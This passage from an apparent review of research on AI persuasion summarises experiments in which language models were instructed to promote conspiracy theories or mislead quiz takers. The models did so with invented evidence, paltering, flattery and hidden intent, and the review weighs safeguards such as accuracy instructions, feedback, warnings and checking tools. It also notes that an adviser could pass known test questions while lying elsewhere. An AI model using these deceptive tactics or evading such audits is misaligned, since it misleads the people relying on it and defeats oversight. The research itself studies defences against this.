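In Study 3, 818 people talked with the same ordinary GPT-4o, but the researchers removed its permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. The effect of promotion dropped to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0. The new instructions weakened arguments for false theories while doing little to weaken arguments against them, which is what a good safeguard should do. Because both changes were made together, the study cannot show whether the model needed an explicit demand for accuracy or whether removing the permission to invent evidence would have been enough.

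The evidence from Study 3 is weaker than that from the first two studies in one respect, because Costello and colleagues did not register it separately and label all its results exploratory. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered only these three studies and described all of them as preregistered. Study 3's participants were also recruited separately and were on average eleven years younger than those in Study 2. Age is unlikely to explain the result, since debunking worked about as well on the younger group and the comparison between promotion and debunking within Study 3 was randomised.

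The instruction worked partly by leading the model to argue against the theory. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, GPT-4o made no real attempt to do so. It often began with accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations, the model argued for the theory and raised belief by roughly 7.6 points, only 64% of the effect in Study 2.

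The overall effect of promotion fell by about 7 points between Study 2 and Study 3. Costello and colleagues attribute this drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but their figures suggest a more even split, with about 4 of the points coming from weaker persuasion in conversations where the model did comply.

The operator, meaning the company or person who builds a service on the model, usually writes the model's instructions and so controls this safeguard. An honest operator could use it to stop a sales assistant or a campaign chatbot from making things up, but a malicious one would leave it out, and the model would then behave as it did in Studies 1 and 2. The researchers present the instruction as a proof of concept rather than a defence against determined misuse.

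### True statements that mislead

Even under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, a model arguing that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 could mention Operation Northwoods, a real 1962 Pentagon proposal to stage incidents as a pretext for war with Cuba. A listener who isn't told that President Kennedy's administration rejected the proposal may take it as a sign that such plots are normal.

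To see whether promotion depended on false claims, the researchers looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In these conversations, promotion still raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. The Study 2 increase nearly matched the average for all of that study's promoting conversations, so GPT-4o could persuade people of falsehoods without saying much that was false.

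The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, which weakens this comparison. A model may stay closer to the truth when a theory has many suggestive facts around it, and such theories may also be the easiest to promote. The accuracy rule also did not remove every falsehood. The average conversation in Study 3 made about 12 concrete claims, of which 5.9%, or 0.7, were still false. Paltering probably explains most of the remaining effect, but the study did not isolate it.

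Paltering is a problem for any safeguard that checks statements one at a time. A fact-checking tool would pass the Operation Northwoods argument, because the argument's only fault is an omission. To catch the omission, the tool would have to check whether the claims together support the conclusion and identify what a fair account would have added.

### Models that argue back

Study 4 tested four models that were among the most advanced at the time, using each developer's default safety settings. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence. Each of the 1,272 participants talked to one model.

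| | Tried to promote the theory when told to | Belief change | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini all complied in most conversations and moved people further than GPT-4o had. When told to debunk, they lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points. They wrote about twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o did in Studies 2 and 3, which may partly explain their larger effect.

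GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. As a result, people who were meant to hear a case for the theory believed it less afterward. A refusal alone would presumably not have changed their belief, so most of this effect came from the model arguing against the theory.

The value of arguing back depends on how accurately the model judges which theories are false. Some conspiracies are real, and a model that opposed anything resembling a conspiracy theory would mislead people about the real ones. Study 4 could not test for this because its sample included so few true theories.

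The developer controls this safeguard, which has an advantage over the accuracy instruction because it worked even when the operator explicitly asked for lies. But the operator can choose another model, and three of the four in Study 4 complied. One developer's safeguard therefore protects the people who use its model but does little to stop a propagandist. Such refusals also affect how realistic experiments with instructed deception are.

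### Who changed their minds most

Costello and colleagues pooled the four studies to look for traits that predicted how far people's beliefs moved. The AI tried to persuade every participant in one direction or the other, so the researchers estimated a swing for each person by adding the expected rise in belief under promotion to the expected fall under debunking. The estimated swing was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to sway and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest.

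Attitudes to AI best predicted how far participants' beliefs moved. Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI was associated with 5.4 more points of movement, while frequent users of AI moved 4.2 points less. Danry and colleagues had found a similar link with trust, but here participants rated their trust before the conversation, so the AI's persuasion cannot have raised the ratings. More educated participants moved slightly less, and neither political views nor age was reliably related to movement.

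People who trusted AI moved more readily both towards false theories and away from them, so a large change in belief is not the same as gullibility. A safeguard that only lowered their trust would also reduce how much they benefit from debunking.

### What people said they would post

Study 4 also tested whether changes in private belief would spread to other people. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy theories, so participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share them. Five language models scored each post for its stance. In a sample of 150 posts that one researcher coded by hand, the models' scores matched the researcher's on the direction of the stance 87% of the time.

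Promotion and debunking moved beliefs by similar amounts but had very different effects on posting. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini had no detectable effect, and GPT-5.2 reduced that share by 20.8 points. When models followed their instructions, debunking affected posting about three times as much as promotion did.

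The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. In support of this, debunking still had the larger effect on posting among participants whose private belief had not moved towards the model's position. Those participants may have concluded that the theory was too contested to endorse publicly.

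This is a practical truth advantage, but it rests on what people said they would do with imaginary posts. Starting positions could also have affected its size. If the numbers of people willing and unwilling to post in favour of a theory were unequal at the start, more people could have switched in one direction than in the other. The same applies to the comparison of large belief changes.

### Correcting the deception afterwards

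Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a false belief went through a corrective debrief before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to ordinary GPT-4o, which received the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and was told to rebut each false claim.

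The debrief lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails was at 10% after the debrief.

After the correction, people believed their theory less than they had at the start, and Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the deception. Comparison with the debunking group is a stricter test. In Study 1, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice the drop among those who were misled and then corrected. In Study 2, the drops were 12.9 points for the debunking group and 3.2 for the corrected group. The comparison is rough, because the second half of the session differed between the groups and the debrief aimed to rebut particular claims rather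 than to persuade. Still, some of the deception's effect may have remained after the correction.

A debrief could also work by making people distrust whatever an AI has told them. Study 4 allows a check on this because the debunking group had a corrective conversation too. The correction reversed the effect of promotion but preserved the effect of debunking, so people did not just discard everything the first model had said.

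Participants gave all these ratings immediately after the correction, once they knew the researchers had arranged for them to be misled. Some may have lowered their ratings because that was clearly the expected response. The studies did not follow up with participants to see whether the correction lasted.

Outside an experiment, the main obstacle to correcting a false belief is that someone has to know a deception took place. In the experiment, the correcting model had the transcript and the secret instructions, and it reached every misled person within minutes. A company that discovered a manipulative chatbot on its platform might be able to do the same from its records. A malicious operator has no reason to correct anyone, and a victim who suspects nothing will not seek a correction.

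### Whether facts do the persuading

An AI may be as persuasive when promoting a false belief as when debunking one because it uses the same method in both cases. It makes many specific, relevant-sounding claims that the listener has no time to check. On this view, people respond to statements that look like evidence, whether or not they are true.

The best evidence that facts matter comes from debunking. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, with an average confidence of about 82 out of 100. Across 1,290 participants, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which changes weakened the effect on belief.

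| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Conversations under the ban contained an average of 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and the model used stories, metaphors and appeals to feeling instead. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so the other features may still have small effects.

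The ban excluded logic and alternative explanations as well as facts, and it seems to have made the model's replies less relevant. Among participants who explained their reaction, 24% of those in this condition complained that the AI was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other conditions. The failure may therefore have come as much from ignoring people's actual reasons as from a lack of facts.

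Whether the AI makes any factual claims seems to matter more than how many it makes. Halving the length of its replies cut the number of claims by about a third without reducing the effect on belief. Across 1,963 conversations in their two experiments, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that each additional specific factual claim was associated with essentially no further change in belief. Conversations with a larger share of logical inferences, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep quiet about a faked moon landing, changed more minds.

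Hackenburg and colleagues found a stronger link between the number of claims a model made and how much it persuaded people. They had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, using eight persuasion strategies. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, and across strategies each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. This result conflicts less with the conspiracy study than it seems to, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared the averages of whole strategies, while the conspiracy study compared individual conversations, in which a stubborn participant may prompt the model to make more claims and still not change their mind. People may also need less evidence to reconsider whether an event happened than to change their view of a policy.

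It is harder to establish whether the facts have to be true. In the political experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other strategies. But falsehood does not seem to have caused the gain in persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that more false claims made a conversation more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims.

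They also tested fabrication directly by telling a version of the Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence that lying adds nothing, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which was very unlikely to have a visible effect on opinions.

The conspiracy experiments varied accuracy far more. Between Study 2 and Study 3, the share of the model's claims that were false when it promoted a conspiracy theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and promotion lost about a third of its effect even where the model kept arguing for the theory. Invented evidence therefore probably does help when the conclusion is false. A model can find plenty of true facts to support either side of a tax policy debate, but few to support the claim that the moon landing was faked. The accuracy instruction may also have made GPT-4o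 sound more hesitant, which would weaken its arguments even if the facts stayed the same.

Beyond some point, more lying does not appear to make an AI more persuasive. In Study 4, Claude's claims were false half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, but Claude had the largest effect of the three. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that listeners respond to how relevant and specific a claim sounds and cannot tell whether it is true.

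Truth may still help indirectly by giving the honest side better material. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand limited their analysis to theories that a fact check had classed as false or mostly false, standard debunking lowered belief by 13.4 points instead of 11.0. None of these studies ran the matching test for promotion, in which a model argues for a false theory without any evidence, real or invented. If belief still rose nearly as much as it does with evidence, promotion would not depend mainly on apparent facts.

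## Misleading advisers, track records and feedback

In a single conversation, people have little to judge an AI by except its arguments. Over repeated use, they can also judge it by its record, and seeing it make several mistakes should make them harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues tested whether this happens in four preregistered experiments, in which people took advice from the same adviser five times in a row. The main safeguard was feedback, which meant telling participants the correct answer after each conversation.

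### Five conversations with the same adviser

Participants first answered all 30 questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them by text chat with "an advisor" and answered those five again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one minute in the first experiment. The instructions said that the adviser might not always be correct, and participants had signed a consent form that mentioned deception.

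On the first four questions, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed adviser did so twice, and an unhelpful adviser never did. All three agreed with the participant's answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not identify the unhelpful adviser by how often it contradicted them. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched.

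### How feedback changed people's reliance

The first experiment gave 120 students feedback, and the second gave 128 students none. In both, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. Because these experiments ran at different times, the third assigned feedback at random among 420 students. It also made the adviser's task harder by using as the fifth question the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser had to talk people out of a correct answer.

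| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Followed helpful adviser | Followed mixed adviser | Followed unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third: participant confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

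In the third experiment, people who got feedback followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. People who got no feedback followed the adviser that had always been wrong 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%. The no-feedback figures come from only 97 people, and chance could easily produce the difference between them (p = 0.35). People without feedback therefore did not detectably penalise an adviser for a bad record, but this is not evidence that a bad record makes an adviser more persuasive.

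Feedback did not always remove the unhelpful adviser's influence. In the first experiment, 61% of people still followed it after seeing it proved wrong four times, well above the roughly 40% expected from chance switching. In the third, 21% followed it, which was not significantly above the chance rate of about 3%, but the group had only about 50 people, so the adviser may well have kept some influence.

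Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, people followed the AI 83% of the time when it disagreed with them on the first question. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin by trusting AI advisers and stop only when they see evidence of failure.

### Learning about the source

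Feedback could help people get better at spotting bad arguments, or it could teach them whether the adviser is usually right. The third experiment helps to separate these explanations because half its participants had no conversation and saw only a static hint, a message naming the AI's answer without giving reasons. With feedback, 25% followed the helpful hints on the last question and 6% followed the unhelpful ones. Without feedback, 19% followed the helpful hints and 16% followed the unhelpful ones.

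Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but in both cases good sources became more persuasive than bad ones when participants received feedback. Since a hint contains no argument to evaluate, participants must have been learning how reliable the source was. The effect of a good record on switching was not significantly larger for conversations than for hints, but its effect on changes in confidence was, barely (p = 0.049).

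This kind of learning has a cost, because a good record makes people easier to mislead. On the last question of the third experiment, every adviser argued for a false answer. Feedback cut acceptance of that answer from 48% to 21% when it came from an unhelpful adviser, but raised it from 38% to 67% when it came from a helpful one. If q is the share of false answers that come from advisers with a good record, then

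acceptance with feedback = 67q + 21(1 − q)

acceptance without feedback = 38q + 48(1 − q).

On these figures, feedback reduces the acceptance of false answers only when q is below about 0.48. This threshold is rough because the groups were small, and it leaves out the benefit of following a reliable adviser when it is right. But feedback would make an AI more persuasive if the AI answered honestly whenever people could check and lied only when they could not.

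### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited through Prolific. Over all five questions, including those on which the adviser supported their original answer, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, the gap was wider, at 83% against 50%.

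The human advisers were not experts, and nearly half the time the experimenters assigned them an answer that the advisers had rejected. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements (for example, that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity") in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

Poor explanations like this may be why human advisers gained so little from a good record. On the last question, people followed the helpful AI 90% of the time and the mixed AI 55%, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. The record mattered significantly more for the AI than for the humans. Each of these groups had between 53 and 77 people.

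A general distrust of humans does not seem to explain the gap. About half of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they were no more likely than the others to follow their adviser's advice. More skilled persuaders might have done better than these volunteers, but *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than experts too.

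### When the truth was easier to argue for

The first experiment found no truth advantage on its final question, where the AI persuaded 82% of people when its answer was false and 76% when it was true. To find out when an advantage does appear, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant, drawn from all four experiments. They used only first and last questions, on which the adviser's record did not determine whether its answer was true. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false.

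Almost all of this advantage came from people who had been confident in their original answer. The researchers' model gives these estimates of how often the AI succeeded.

| Initial confidence | AI argues for a false answer against a participant who is right | AI argues for a true answer against a participant who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

Confidence reduced the AI's influence more among people who were right than among people who were wrong, probably because those who were right for good reasons could recognise problems in the AI's case. Unsure people moved about as easily in either direction, which fits Costello and colleagues' finding that promoting and debunking a conspiracy theory had near-equal effects on people who were undecided about it.

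The advantage of true answers over false ones also depended on conversation. In the first four questions of the third experiment, people without feedback accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones when the AI argued for them. When it gave hints instead, they accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones. The true answers were therefore not more believable in themselves, and had an advantage only when the AI explained them.

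Some of the advantage of true positions may come from the model rather than from their truth. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have given the right answers if asked neutrally, so they may argue better for what they would say anyway. The AI also gave up its assigned position in 8% of conversations where that position was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 where it was true. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When told to argue that the jar was half full on day 5 (the correct answer is day 9), the AI conceded 54% of the time.

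Excluding the conversations in which the AI conceded reduces the overall truth advantage to 81% against 73%, just short of statistical significance. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then removed the questions that produced the most concessions, including the sourdough one, but newer models may also be better at sticking to a false position.

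On the last question, human advisers persuaded people of true answers 65% of the time and false ones 33% of the time, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between true and false answers was larger for human advisers, but not significantly so, which makes this weak evidence that truth matters less when an AI is arguing. The humans' gap was widest, at 74% against 26%, when they had to argue against their own original answer. That comparison divides about 120 conversations into four groups, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but people may well find it hard to defend a claim they think is false.

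### Flattery, careful thought and expertise

Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the persuasive strategies in all 3,563 conversations. When the AI disagreed with the participant, its odds of success were about 1.5 times as high if it flattered them, for example by praising their reasoning, and higher by a similar amount if it made misleading statements. Success was less common when it appealed to authority or acknowledged the participant's point before correcting it.

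These associations do not show which strategies work. An AI might flatter people because they are already starting to agree, or acknowledge their objections because they are resisting. To reduce this problem, the researchers analysed only the AI's opening message and accounted for what the participant had written first. Flattery was then the only strategy that still predicted success. Even so, an AI can persuade people without it. GPT-5 was highly persuasive, yet on comparable questions it used flattery in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

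Paltering alone was rare. Only 51 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, perhaps because the experimenters had explicitly allowed the AI to lie. The count is uncertain, since the two human coders who tested the labels often disagreed about what was misleading.

Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade. The AI's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. People who reported more training in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own but were no better at resisting the AI. Because the questions were chosen to be counterintuitive, ordinary expertise may have helped less than it would on other questions.

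### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues also compared AI with human advisers, but paid for results. The latest version, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2026), adds a follow-up experiment with a second model.

In the main experiment, 1,242 Americans took part in a ten-question quiz. Some answered alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was told to steer the quiz taker towards the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic payment. The follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and replaced forecasting questions with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

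| Persuader | Accuracy of people answering alone | Accuracy when steered to the right answer | Accuracy when steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Both models' misleading arguments lowered accuracy more than their helpful ones raised it. But the starting point matters, as it does with Danry and colleagues' belief scale. People who already get 70% right can gain at most 30 points but can lose 70. Claude produced about 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out the 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, Claude's helpful arguments raised accuracy by 15.3 points and its misleading ones lowered it by 10.9. The experiment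 therefore does not show that Claude was better at deceiving than at informing.

Claude's clearest advantage over human persuaders, though, was in deception. With the easiest questions excluded, people followed Claude's wrong advice 50% of the time and the humans' wrong advice 41% of the time. For right advice, the difference was under 3 percentage points and no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek, too, was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers (35% against 28%), but those human persuaders came from the earlier experiment, so assignment to the two groups was not random.

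Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. It also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", which were associated with greater success. The humans may have lost partly because they typed less, and a bonus for winning does not give someone more to say in a three-minute conversation.

### Noticing false arguments without feedback

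Schoenegger and colleagues gave people no feedback after each quiz answer and revealed the correct answers only in a debriefing at the end. Even so, people's willingness to follow Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their willingness to follow its right advice did not fall detectably. The results for DeepSeek showed the same pattern, but people's reliance on human persuaders stayed level.

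The researchers suggest that quiz takers noticed some of the false arguments and began to trust the source less. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. Knowledgeable people are more likely to have this experience and less likely to need advice, so the comparison may overstate how much quiz takers learned. The models' repetitive style could also have put people off. That would do little harm when a model argued for the right answer, because many people would have chosen it anyway.

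These results seem to conflict with those of Jones and colleagues, whose participants kept following a consistently wrong adviser when they had no feedback. The questions probably explain the difference. One quiz question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. Anyone who knows the answer can tell that an adviser arguing for Lassie is wrong, so their own knowledge serves as feedback on the adviser.

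The reasoning questions offered far less of this. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The experimenters also arranged for participants to be wrong on half of the first four questions, so when participants disagreed with the adviser, they had little evidence of who was wrong. Those without feedback still rejected many of the unhelpful adviser's false answers, but they trusted it no less on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

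In everyday use, feedback on an AI's advice often comes late or not at all. Scalable oversight has the same problem, because a judge who could soon learn the right answer would have less need for the AI's argument. The experimenters gave immediate, authoritative feedback, but outside the laboratory people may also have to decide whether to trust the source of a correction.

An organisation could get some feedback by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. This should expose an adviser that is wrong about everything, but not one that could recognise the test questions and answer them correctly. Passing the test would also give that adviser a good track record, which made false answers more persuasive in the third experiment.

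### Misleading people without making them suspicious

An adviser that misleads people too aggressively may be easier to detect. In a human decision-making test reported in Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), the more aggressively misleading model lowered the share of correct decisions but also made people more suspicious.

More manipulation does not always buy more influence, either. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial or emotional problems with an assistant. One version was neutral, another had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics. In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral assistant, 61.4% with the plain manipulator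 and 59.6% with the one using tactics. (The abstract gives slightly different figures for the first two.)

The tactics did not add to the harm, but they may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial problems, 28.9% of the people who faced the tactics (about 11 of 38) mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who faced the plain manipulator (about 5 of 38). With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful.

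Models can also hide their persuasive intent when instructed to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 study of AI shopping assistants, participants rarely detected models that had these instructions. Participants who learned afterwards that a chatbot had manipulated them valued their choices less, while those who had used an ordinary search page did not. People may therefore lose some trust in a manipulative assistant, but only if someone reveals what it did.

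Suspicion does not necessarily protect people while they are being persuaded. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a shopping assistant promote one of two products. They estimate that about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product, and the figure was about the same whether or not people had noticed the steering. A safeguard that only makes people aware of an adviser's motive may therefore leave their decisions unchanged.

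## Warnings, checking tools and prompts to think, tested on wrong AI answers

Feedback on earlier answers protects people only if someone knows the right answers. Developers can also build safeguards into the interface that don't require knowing them, such as a warning under the text box, a button that checks a claim, a delay before the advice appears, or a second model that looks for mistakes. Most experiments on these safeguards have used wrong answers that nobody designed to persuade. A safeguard that works against such errors could still fail against deliberate deception.

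### General warnings

Many AI assistants display a warning that they can make mistakes. The warning costs the developer almost nothing and is meant to get users to check the assistant's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to hallucinations, which are plausible but inaccurate answers. It focuses on advisers that an organisation offers as its own, such as an airline's customer-service chatbot. The review separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A warning acts on scepticism, and it protects people only if their scepticism then changes what they do.

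The review suggests that warnings often don't work. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not significantly change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues discredited AI as a source before people read AI-written misinformation. This lowered people's general trust in AI, but the misinformation influenced them about as much as it would have otherwise.

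Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and on estimating quantities from pictures. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some settings, but in general none made people better at telling good advice from bad. The measures resemble the hypothetical safeguard that lowers acceptance of honest and deceptive arguments alike. Participants also became more confident after some poor decisions about whether to follow the AI.

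More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people where a particular AI system tended to fail, and people then caught more of its errors on three tasks. But someone must first find out where the system fails, and a deliberately deceptive adviser could also give false answers elsewhere.

Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of organisations' own AI advisers in real use, so it is unclear whether a company's name on a chatbot makes people less careful. All 18 studies in their summary table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, took it seriously but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. The review also mentions a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's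 website. The tribunal held the airline responsible.

### Tools for checking a claim

A checking tool makes verification quick. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, some of it absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

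The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was. They also randomly gave participants one of four interfaces: no checking tool, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, or a button that participants had to click to continue.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain that a conversational style made people less likely to assume that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment, and so more trusting. They call this assumption the negative machine heuristic.

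The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check. Nearly half of the participants used the check when it was optional, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news report (McVerry, 2026). An optional tool that helps only the half who use it will have about half the average effect of one that everybody uses. The share who check could well be lower outside an experiment, since these participants knew they were testing a product and some of the claims were hard to believe.

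People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so comparing them with people who do not check can overstate the tool's effect. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click it. But every participant received false information, so the experiment could not show whether the tool also made people doubt correct answers. The falsehoods were deliberate, but each came in a single reply, and the assistant did not argue for it afterwards.

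Citing sources is a lighter form of the same safeguard. A review by Blanchard and colleagues describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which adding explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The review suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

### Checking the answer by online research

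People might catch more errors if they had the time and money to investigate properly. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their main experiment with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. The freelancers earned a base rate of $17.50 per question.

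For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave new estimates, and spent about 20 minutes researching online without generative AI before giving their final estimates. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions and simply made mistakes on the rest. Participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

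About half the participants also received the safeguard, a list of six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One list suggested looking up the exact meaning of a Lojban word. The lists did not help, as participants who received one were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Always agreeing with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Among the first 67 participants, those with a list did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). There was no such difference among the remaining 39, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

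Participants' research also failed to correct their mistaken trust in GPT-4. Afterwards, both groups were more confident in its answer than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Over the whole procedure, though, they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. In an exploratory analysis, people with the list moved just as far towards wrong answers as people without it, but less far towards right ones.

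Participants' written comments suggest why their confidence rose. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One who had become surer of a wrong answer wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This reasoning is sound only if the research would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose that research exposes a wrong answer with probability r and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the AI is right by

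1 / (1 − r).

If an AI is right 75% of the time and checking has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong answer, finding nothing should raise a person's confidence in the answer from 75% to 86%. If checking has only a 10% chance, confidence should rise to just 77%. The real chance was probably low for many of these questions. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 had suggested for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

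Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The experiment did not isolate that bias, because everyone in the main groups saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right. In the longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that this group's scores varied much more than those in the main groups. Two of the ten, at 90% and 88%, outscored all 106 people in the main groups, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved people's scores towards GPT-4's own accuracy, raising those of weak researchers and lowering those of strong ones. This is only a suggestion to test, because the separate group was small and was not part of the random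 assignment.

Automating the research did not help either. The researchers had one model break each answer into separate facts, used a search-based tool to check them, and had the model give a final verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

### Making people think before they see the advice

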